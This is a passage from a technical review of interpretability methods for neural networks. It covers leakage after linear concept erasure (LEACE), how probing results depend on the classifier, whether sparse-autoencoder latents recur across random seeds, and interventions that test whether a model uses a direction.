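A classifier trained to recover an erased concept can do no better than guessing across a whole dataset and still do much better than guessing on part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among nurses. He and colleagues show that such leakage is unavoidable if the erased concept is correlated with another concept that stays linearly readable.

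Their main case is a set of chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the concept to erase was the presence of a chest drain and the property to keep was a collapsed lung. Of the images with a drain, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score is on average g higher for images with a collapsed lung than for images without one, whether or not there is a drain. The difference in diagnoses alone would then raise the average score of images with a drain by 0.88g − 0.11g = 0.77g over the others. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal, so among images with the same diagnosis, those with a drain must score 0.77g lower on average. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that shift to detect the drain.

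He and colleagues found both consequences in activations from the X-ray model RAD-DINO. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73, and a linear probe given the diagnosis could still detect drains with an AUROC of 0.61. Part of this remaining signal came from estimation error, but even when they fitted LEACE on the test images, the AUROC for drains within the two diagnoses was still 0.56 and 0.53.

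They propose a variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis instead. On the images used to fit it, the within-diagnosis figures fell to 0.50 and 0.48. On new images, the probe for collapsed lungs kept an AUROC of 0.87, but drains were about as easy to detect as after LEACE (0.62 against 0.61). The variant has to estimate a separate direction for healthy lungs, and only about 100 of the fitting images showed a drain without a collapsed lung.

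The damage to the probe for collapsed lungs counts as interference under Naowarat and colleagues' definition, but it comes largely from the correlation between the labels. The same may be true in BERT, where removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this increase to an overlap between the profession and gender subspaces. But if most nurses in the data are women, the mean vector for nurses differs from those for other professions partly in gender, so erasing profession also removes some gender information even if the network represents the two separately. Fitting the eraser on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in every profession would rule out that explanation, and any remaining interference would be better evidence of overlap in the network.

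## Does the result depend on the classifier?

Retention and leakage are accuracies of a trained classifier, so they depend on the classifier as well as on the activations. One classifier can detect a concept perfectly from the same activations on which another does no better than guessing.

### What each classifier can use

Logistic regression with the usual penalty, ½‖w‖², gives the same predictions in any rotated basis. If a rotation Q turns every activation a into Qa, the weights Qw give the same scores as w did, because (Qw)·(Qa) = w·a, and the same penalty, because rotation preserves length. So if w is the best solution in the old basis, Qw is the best solution in the new one. The predictions can depend on the basis if researchers first rescale each coordinate to a variance of 1, as many do, because the rescaling depends on the choice of axes.

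A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits the data repeatedly by comparing a single coordinate with a threshold. The method therefore favours concepts that line up with single coordinates. Suppose a concept has a d′ of 3 along one direction, spread evenly over 100 independent coordinates. The sum of the coordinates has an AUROC of 0.98, but each coordinate alone has a d′ of 0.3 and an AUROC of 0.58, so no single split helps much.

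A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an activation the most common label among the closest training examples. Rotation doesn't change distances, so it doesn't change these predictions. But every coordinate contributes to the distance, including irrelevant ones. If two classes are 2 apart along one axis and 1,000 other coordinates each have a variance of 1, a difference in class adds 4 to a squared distance that averages about 2,000 and typically varies by about 90.

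A multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes many weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, applies a non-linear function to each and combines the results. With enough units and data, it can approximate almost any function of the activation, so the MLP itself may compute the concept from other information.

### Diagonal boundaries and axis-aligned scores

Suppose x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the concept is present when x + y > 1. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly with one diagonal line. A decision tree can only make horizontal and vertical cuts, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase. If it divides the square into k vertical strips of equal width and makes the best horizontal cut in each, it misclassifies 1/(4k) of the examples, which is 25% with one strip, 5% with five and 1% with 25. After a 45° rotation that puts the concept on one axis,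 the tree needs only one split to separate the classes perfectly.

This difference affected older research on disentanglement, which aims to give each factor of an image, such as size or colour, its own coordinate. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard disentanglement score, which is high if each coordinate carries only one factor, with a new score that is high if different factors occupy perpendicular subspaces, whatever the axes. On artificial data with ten coordinates, a random rotation lowered the standard score from 0.99 to 0.21 and left the new one at 0.98.

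They then trained 2,160 variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers, add random noise to those numbers, and rebuild the image from the result. They measured how each score correlated with how well three kinds of classifier could predict the factors. The table averages the correlations over six image datasets.

| Score | Random forest | Logistic regression | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
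| Disentanglement (depends on the axes) | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonality (ignores the axes) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On dSprites, the disentanglement score had a correlation of 0.94 with random-forest performance and 0.38 with logistic regression, but on Cars3D its correlation was negative for all three classifiers. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect, because trees split the data on one coordinate at a time. A random forest is therefore a reasonable test of whether a *coordinate* isolates a concept, as people claim for the latents of sparse autoencoders, but a poor test of whether some direction does.

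### Nearest neighbours and the choice of basis

A classifier that uses only distances can make the choice of basis look unimportant. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tried to detect image classifiers' errors, a different task from reading a concept. They subtracted the part of each activation that a given basis could reconstruct, then measured how far the remainder was from the remainders of correctly classified training images in the predicted class.

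PCA, an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder came within 0.2 points of one another. The variational autoencoder's lead of 0.1 points was within the noise from random data splits. Shin and Kim say the results were close because nearest neighbours don't depend on coordinates. This fully explains a tie only when the bases differ by a rotation. The three methods probably also left out similar parts of the activation.

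A TopK sparse autoencoder scored about 2 points lower, because it can choose different latents for similar inputs. Suppose it has two perpendicular latents and keeps only the stronger one for each input. The activations (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are 0.03 apart, but subtracting the kept latent leaves (0, 0.49) and (0.49, 0), which are 0.69 apart. This puts sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage with a nearest-neighbour classifier, even if their individual latents match concepts well.

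### A concept that no linear classifier finds

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The concept is present when x and y differ (their exclusive-or), so the positive examples are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negative examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and logistic regression gives both coordinates zero weight. Every direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the scores of both classes are symmetric around zero. (A hand-picked rule, x + y < 1, gets three of the four points right, but minimising logistic loss doesn't lead to it.)

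An MLP with two hidden units classifies all four points correctly. Its output is

1 − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y),

which is 1 if x and y differ and −1 if they match. This perfect score doesn't show that the network under study ever compared x with y. The activation contains both values, and the probe can do the comparison.

### Black and white, mine and yours

OthelloGPT is a similar case. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer network to predict legal moves, then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it doesn't do so in a simple linear form.

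*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the relabelling mentioned in the first section, which labels each stone as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). The table gives the range of accuracy across the layers and adds the non-linear probes.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
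| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

A stone is black if it belongs to the player to move on Black's turn, or to the opponent on White's turn. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from the two. This also explains why the linear probe levelled off at 75%. Li and colleagues counted about 53% of squares as empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

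The non-linear probes were accurate, but the apparent non-linearity came from the labels. Training separate linear probes for Black's turns and White's turns could also have shown this, without the new labels. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for "black" should do about as well as the ownership probe. The same check is worth trying whenever only a non-linear probe succeeds, although it requires a good guess about which second variable to split on.

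*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board. A linear probe identified the state of the squares with 99.4% accuracy. After the directions it used for each square were removed, a retrained probe reached only 33%, no better than random. In BERT, by contrast, removing a classifier's gender direction left almost all the gender information readable. The OthelloGPT paper concludes that the network has only one representation of the board, but the retrained probe was also linear, so it couldn't have detected a non-linear copy.

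### Random labels

A flexible probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

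| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP memorises easily, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is not evidence of non-linear structure. Selectivity also depends on the activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

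*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to judging a probe's selectivity by its accuracy on random labels. One probe in the paper reached 74% on them and so looked the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. High accuracy on random labels doesn't necessarily come from the probe alone, because activations that separate words well make any labelling of words easier to learn.

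The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes use more than position.

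### Untrained networks and paired probes

Training a probe on an untrained network shows how much the probe can extract from the input and the network's architecture alone. In OthelloGPT, even a non-linear probe had an error rate of about 25% on random weights, so it couldn't compute the board from the information about the moves that an untrained network preserves. However, this control can't show whether the trained network or the probe did the last step, which is to compute a piece's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is.

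The baseline from an untrained network can be high. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe for memorised text had an average effect of 0.19 in an untrained 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.32 in the trained one, so more than half the effect needed no training. A cut-off can hide such a baseline. Nalagatla and colleagues found almost no concepts in random networks because they required a score of at least 0.75, but average scores in those networks were still 0.60 to 0.68, where chance is 0.5.

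Comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one shows whether the classifier's flexibility matters, but the result can depend on the amount of data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looked for signs of misconceptions in language models' activations. With 565 examples, a non-linear probe (an MLP) scored lower than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, the MLP scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in F1. A tie on a small dataset may mean only that the MLP had too little data.

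A more flexible probe can perform worse than a simpler one. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), an MLP did worse than logistic regression on word counts. *PoolBench* (2026) reports that detection of hard concepts stayed near chance with both linear and non-linear probes in three language models. It concludes that a more expressive classifier wouldn't detect them either, but one MLP's failure doesn't show that every other classifier would fail.

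### What linear erasure leaves

LEACE makes the class means equal, but the classes can still differ in other ways. In the exclusive-or example the means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the MLP still scores 100%. The classes can also differ in spread. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for negatives and 3 for positives, the score has an AUROC of 0.5 but its absolute value has an AUROC of 0.80.

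Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured how well an MLP could still read a concept after LEACE.

| Data | Concept | Before | After LEACE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | Gender | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| BERT vectors of biographies | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Vectors of tweets | Dialect, as a proxy for race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% |

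On similar BERT vectors, Naowarat and colleagues had measured leakage of only 58.6% after LEACE. LEACE also made gender harder to learn, which accuracy doesn't fully capture. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore also measured description length, which is higher when a probe is harder to train to a given accuracy. For the biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while their own non-linear method raised it to about 190.

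That method learns a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes match. To lower accuracy for gender to 55.9%, it had to discard 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy for profession fell from 80% to 66%. LEACE removes one dimension and hardly changes accuracy for profession. The gender information that a linear classifier can read therefore fits in one direction, but the rest is spread over much of the space.

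Some of the damage to profession information came from allowing only projections. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) instead trained an autoencoder whose decoder receives the gender label separately, so the compressed vector doesn't need to contain it. When accuracy on gender was about 56%, accuracy on profession was still about 74%. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) add a step to LEACE that removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. They then repeatedly edit the activations to defeat a non-linear probe, which they retrain every eight rounds.

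Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that preventing one non-linear classifier from detecting a concept doesn't guarantee that another can't detect it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), MLPs had chance accuracy after one attempt at erasure, while a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel still had about 80% accuracy. The MLPs failed because they were hard to train on the edited activations, which still contained the concept. The paper therefore reports the highest accuracy from ten runs, three with MLPs and seven with differently tuned support vector machines.

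## Does the same direction come back under another random seed?

Changing the classifier can change what researchers read from the same activations, and rerunning the same method can also return a different direction. The right test for differences between runs depends on where the method's randomness comes from.

The difference of means and linear discriminant analysis use no random seed and always give the same direction for the same examples. Exact PCA also gives the same direction, apart from its sign, unless two components tie for the most variance. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has a single best solution, so a solver that runs long enough reaches it from any starting point. For all of these methods, changing the examples rather than the seed tests whether the direction is stable.

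Sparse autoencoders, distributed alignment search and text-trained vectors like ReFT-r1 start from random weights and can reach different solutions even on identical data. The order of the training data is usually random too. The network under study was also trained with a random seed, and training it again with another seed would produce a different network.

### New examples, same formula

Suppose researchers draw two separate samples, each with n positive and n negative examples, and compute the difference of means on both. Each estimate is the true difference Δ plus an error. In high dimensions the two errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to Δ, so the cosine similarity of the estimates is about

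‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 2V/n),

where V is the within-class variance summed over all coordinates. Take 768 uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1 each, and class means that are 3 apart. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine similarity is 9/(9 + 1.54) = 0.85. With 50 it is 9/(9 + 30.7) = 0.23, which puts the two estimates 77° apart. Yet a direction fitted to 50 examples per class would still have an AUROC of about 0.84 on new examples. A respectable detector can therefore use a direction that the next sample would not reproduce.

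Zhao, Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of test on logistic regression in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024). GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". For each concept, the researchers fitted a direction to a random sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions, and repeated this 1,000 times. For "bird", the directions had cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with one another in the second-to-last layer of three language models.

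Zhao and colleagues propose describing a concept by a cloud of directions, because the concept may occupy a subspace. But sampling error would also scatter estimates of a single true direction, so the scatter isn't evidence that the concept has several dimensions. In their steering test, one direction fitted to all the examples did about as well as the centre of the cloud.

The test was also lenient because any two samples shared about 18% of their examples, and GPT-4o wrote all the examples. If its positive descriptions were longer than its negative ones, every resample would mix length into the direction in the same way. Detecting this would require examples from another source.

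### Two networks have no common axes

Cosine similarity between directions from two separately trained networks means little, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, as described in the first section. If one network stores sentiment along (1, 0) and a rotated copy that behaves identically stores it along (0, 1), their sentiment directions have a cosine similarity of 0.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a rotation can completely hide agreement between runs. They trained three autoencoders with different seeds on one network, Pythia-70M, and 64% of the latents had a close counterpart in both of the other runs. When they randomly rotated the dictionary used for comparison, no latent had a close counterpart any more, even though the rotation left every angle within that dictionary unchanged.

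To compare a concept direction u in one network with a direction v for the same concept in another, researchers can run both networks on the same inputs and fit a rotation Q that brings the first network's activations as close as possible to the second's. They can then compare Qu with v. The fit needs more inputs than dimensions, because otherwise part of the rotation is arbitrary. If the two activation spaces differ by more than a rotation, a general invertible matrix M may fit better. A pattern p then becomes Mp, while a filter f becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀf, which keeps its scores the same.

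A simpler option is to correlate the scores u·aᵢ and v·bᵢ over new inputs. This needs no alignment, but the scores may also correlate because both directions correspond to the same unwanted property.

The seed studies below retrain only the autoencoder, so they can't show whether a retrained network would represent a concept the same way. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that found similar autoencoder feature spaces in different language models, especially in middle layers.

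### Matching two dictionaries

Even when two sparse autoencoders are trained on the same network, their latents come in no fixed order, so comparing them requires matching the latents first. The *best match* of a latent is the latent in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity to it, and several latents can have the same best match. *One-to-one matching* gives every latent a different partner, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity.

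For example, suppose one dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and the other contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both latents in the first dictionary best match (1, 0) in the second, with similarities of 1 and 0.96, which average 0.98. One-to-one matching has to pair (0.96, 0.28) with (0, 1), where the similarity is only 0.28, so the average falls to 0.64.

In large dictionaries the two rules mostly agree, and it matters more whether encoder vectors must match as well as decoder vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching pairs it with the same latent in the other run for both encoder and decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compared this rule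 with a looser one on autoencoders for images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 2% passed the stricter test.

Average similarity can also mislead. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found an average matched similarity of about 0.5 between TopK autoencoders on a vision model, and took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a change of seed. But the average would also be 0.5 if every latent's direction had rotated by 60° and none had survived.

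With more than two runs, one can estimate how often each latent reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent's reappearance probability as the chance that an independently trained autoencoder contains a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The estimate is the fraction of the other runs that contain such a match.

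### What chance would give

The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. A latent's best match is the highest of many similarities, so the value expected by chance is larger, at most about √(2 ln F/d) for F candidates. For 16,384 candidates, this is 0.16.

A threshold of 0.7 is therefore far above chance, but it is still a loose definition of "the same direction". Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46° apart, and only about half of the squared length of each lies along the other.

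Random vectors are also the wrong baseline if all the vectors in the space point roughly the same way. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations into clusters and compared the cluster centres, which some autoencoders use as starting directions. The average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.36 in a language model and 0.30 in a vision model. After they subtracted the mean activation, both figures fell to about zero. If the mean isn't subtracted, unrelated directions can seem to agree because they all contain it.

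### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders from different random seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Each had 32,768 latents, and by their strict test, the two shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and rose when they trained longer.

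They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no counterpart. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

Latents that recurred had better explanations on average, but some that didn't recur were also easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other run was only 0.10.

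Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to measure how much latents differ in how often they recur. On average, a latent reappeared in another run with a probability of about 0.75. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, at least partly because the test ignores encoder vectors. About half the latents were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

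The type of autoencoder matters too, as their results for the same layer show.

| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

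When both autoencoders explain 86% of the variance, L1 has more stable latents than TopK but uses almost three times as many per token. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable. In *Position*, however, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent, and their TopK autoencoders reached an average matched similarity of 0.80 on language-model activations. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that differences in the number of latents that never activate may explain part of the disagreement.

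The unstable latents in GPT-2 had little effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on what remained. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Even so, removing the unstable latents worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far less than removing the stable ones. These results are averages, so a particular unstable latent could still matter for a rare concept.

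Explanations of unstable latents tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of explanations of stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A latent for a semantic concept is thus more likely to be stable than one for spelling.

More training reduces the unstable share up to a point. In GPT-2, it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has trained for long enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. In Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations, but only 2% of the latents passed the strict test, compared with 29%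 at 50 million.

Even these figures may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

Testing stability across seeds reveals a problem that explanation scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Many latents still had high-scoring explanations, much as Heap and colleagues had found for other random networks.

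### Unstable latents in a recurring subspace

A latent may fail to recur because the new dictionary misses that part of the space or divides it differently. The three directions 120° apart from the section on unsupervised methods illustrate the second case. Sparsity favoured those directions over their opposites because every input lay exactly on one of them. If inputs can point anywhere in the plane, either the original directions or their opposites can rebuild any input from at most two latents, so sparsity no longer favours one set. If one run learns the original set and another learns the opposites, each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent counts as recurring even though both sets span the same plane.

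Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly under every seed, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The autoencoders still learned a similar subspace for them across runs.

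Even here, rotation within the plane is probably only part of the explanation. If 20 latents from one run were scattered at random around a plane, nearly every latent from another run would lie within 46° of one of them. A figure of 0.25 suggests that the autoencoders used only a few latents for the plane, or that many of the latents lay partly outside it.

In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable latents captured another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because the unstable latents effectively fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and a random vector has more than half its squared length in a subspace of that size. An equal number of stable latents fill about 620. More convincing evidence comes from a classifier trained on one run to tell unstable decoder vectors from the rest, which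 did about equally well on another run. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

If a concept lies in such a region, which latent represents it depends partly on the seed. A difference of means computed from labelled activations doesn't depend on how the autoencoder divided the region, so it can still be reproducible.

### Remedies

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Among latents that survived training, the share that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived, so the number of shared latents rose less, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that training a smaller dictionary would bring much of the benefit, but they did not test this.

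Their baseline is also surprisingly low. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable in the same layer of the same model without any penalty. They used a looser test and a smaller dictionary, and differences in training may account for the rest of the gap.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have a dot product of exactly 1, so that, ignoring biases, a latent responds with strength 1 to its own decoder vector. The encoder can still tilt to cancel interference. In the example with two correlated concepts, the encoder vector (1, −1.33) has a dot product of 1 with its decoder vector (1, 0). On Gemma-2-2B, aligned TopK dictionaries resembled each other more than standard ones did throughout training. This advantage might not last, because training covered only 50 million tokens and Lim and colleagues found that most latents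 become stable later than that.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from several autoencoders, dropped near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction. The method requires training several autoencoders to produce one, and it may miss rare concepts that few runs find.

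The most disputed remedy is the archetypal autoencoder of Fel and colleagues. It requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of data points, or close to one. In practice, these points are cluster centres. The constraint should make dictionaries trained from different seeds more similar, and Fel and colleagues reported that it made dictionaries much more stable.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung object that the runs used the same centres and started with decoder vectors equal to them. The dictionaries therefore started out identical, and their agreement after training shows only that training did not make them diverge. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, they trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the same initial decoder vectors. The table shows the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between matched latents of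 two runs, so lower values mean greater stability.

| Autoencoder | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start improves stability more without the constraint than with it. In a separate test on the language model, archetypal autoencoders had random starts instead. The average distance from a latent to the nearest latent in the other run fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary autoencoders it fell to about 0.17.

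This is strong evidence that the shared start, not the constraint, produced the stability in these settings, which cover only one class of images and one layer of a small language model. Brzozowski and Chung also kept the cluster centres fixed, so a useful further test would be to recompute them from different data for each run.

A shared seed can be easy to miss. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, that all the autoencoders in it had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another study match latents between neighbouring layers.

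### What to vary and what to report

Re-estimating a direction on a hundred or more resamples takes little compute with a difference of means or PCA. Each resample should keep related examples together, such as both members of a matched pair or all texts by one author, because treating them as independent understates the variation. It is useful to report the sample size and the median and 5th percentile of the cosine similarities between estimates. Repeating the estimate on data from a second source tests for biases that resampling can't reveal.

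Researchers testing a trained direction should vary the starting weights and the data order, first separately and then together. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues kept the data order fixed, so their figures may be too favourable. If the direction is an autoencoder latent, each run should select the latent again using the same labelled examples.

A report of cosine similarities should also include each run's AUROC, leakage and purity, because two directions can differ and still work equally well, as in the earlier "p and q" network. Comparisons between retrained networks should start with these same measures, because they don't require aligning the networks.

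The number of runs needed depends on the claim. A few may be enough for an average over thousands of latents, but not for a claim about one particular latent. If a latent recurs in all N other runs, the probability that it recurs in a new run could still be as low as 0.05^(1/N), at 95% confidence.

| Other runs, all with a match | Lowest plausible reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
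| 9 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Ten runs in total are thus a reasonable minimum for a claim about a single latent, but calling that latent stable by Gerasimov and colleagues' definition takes about 60 runs.

Papers that report the share of latents that recur across seeds should state the matching rule and give results at several thresholds, both for all latents and for only those that are ever active. They should also average the share over different choices of reference run. To show the spread, the standard deviation or full range across runs is more informative than the standard error, which shrinks as runs are added even if individual runs vary just as much. Geiger and colleagues reported only the best run for distributed alignment search, so their result doesn't show how much runs vary.

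## Does the model use the direction?

A direction can separate two classes perfectly and still have no effect on what a network outputs. Suppose a small network sorts reviews into film reviews and restaurant reviews. At one layer its activation is a = (t, s), where t is +1 for films and −1 for restaurants, and s is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The network answers "film" if

2a₁ + 0a₂ > 0.

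A probe along (0, 1) predicts sentiment with 100% accuracy, but changing the second coordinate, a₂, never changes the predicted topic because the later weights don't use it. Sentiment may be present only because words like "delicious" indicate both topic and sentiment. If the network also predicted a star rating from a₂, it would use the sentiment direction for the rating but not for the topic, so a claim that a network uses a direction has to specify the output.

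### Adding, removing and setting

Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activation while the network runs and comparing the outputs. The table shows three common interventions along a unit vector v.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of v | a + αv | A push along v is enough to change the output |
| Remove the component along v | a − (a·v)v | The output depended on the score |
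| Set the score to c | a + (c − a·v)v | The output follows the value of the score |

Distributed alignment search uses the last one, with c equal to the score of another input.

Removing the component sets the score to zero, which isn't always neutral. If negative reviews score about 4 and positive ones about 6, a score of zero is lower than any real review's. The output may then change only because the later layers don't normally receive such an activation. Setting every score to 5 removes the same information but stays within the normal range.

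Adding a vector or removing a component can both give misleading results. Adding a vector can change the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' example with a dormant neuron. Removing a component can have no effect even though the network uses it. For example, if a₁ and a₂ both equal the sentiment s, and the network answers "positive" when a₁ + a₂ > 0, removing either coordinate alone leaves every answer the same.

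Adding any large enough vector to an activation changes the output, so researchers repeat the test with random directions. The control for adding αv is adding αr, where r is a random unit vector. Both added vectors have the same length, so the comparison shows how much of the effect comes from length alone. When the test instead removes the component along v, removing the component along r is too weak a control, because in 4,096 dimensions that component is typically only 1/64 as long as the activation a. Subtracting (a·v)r makes the two changes equally long.

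Activations also tend to vary little along random directions, so a stricter control is the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts, scaled to the same length as v. As with detection, none of these controls tests whether v represents only the concept.

### How reliably does adding a vector work?

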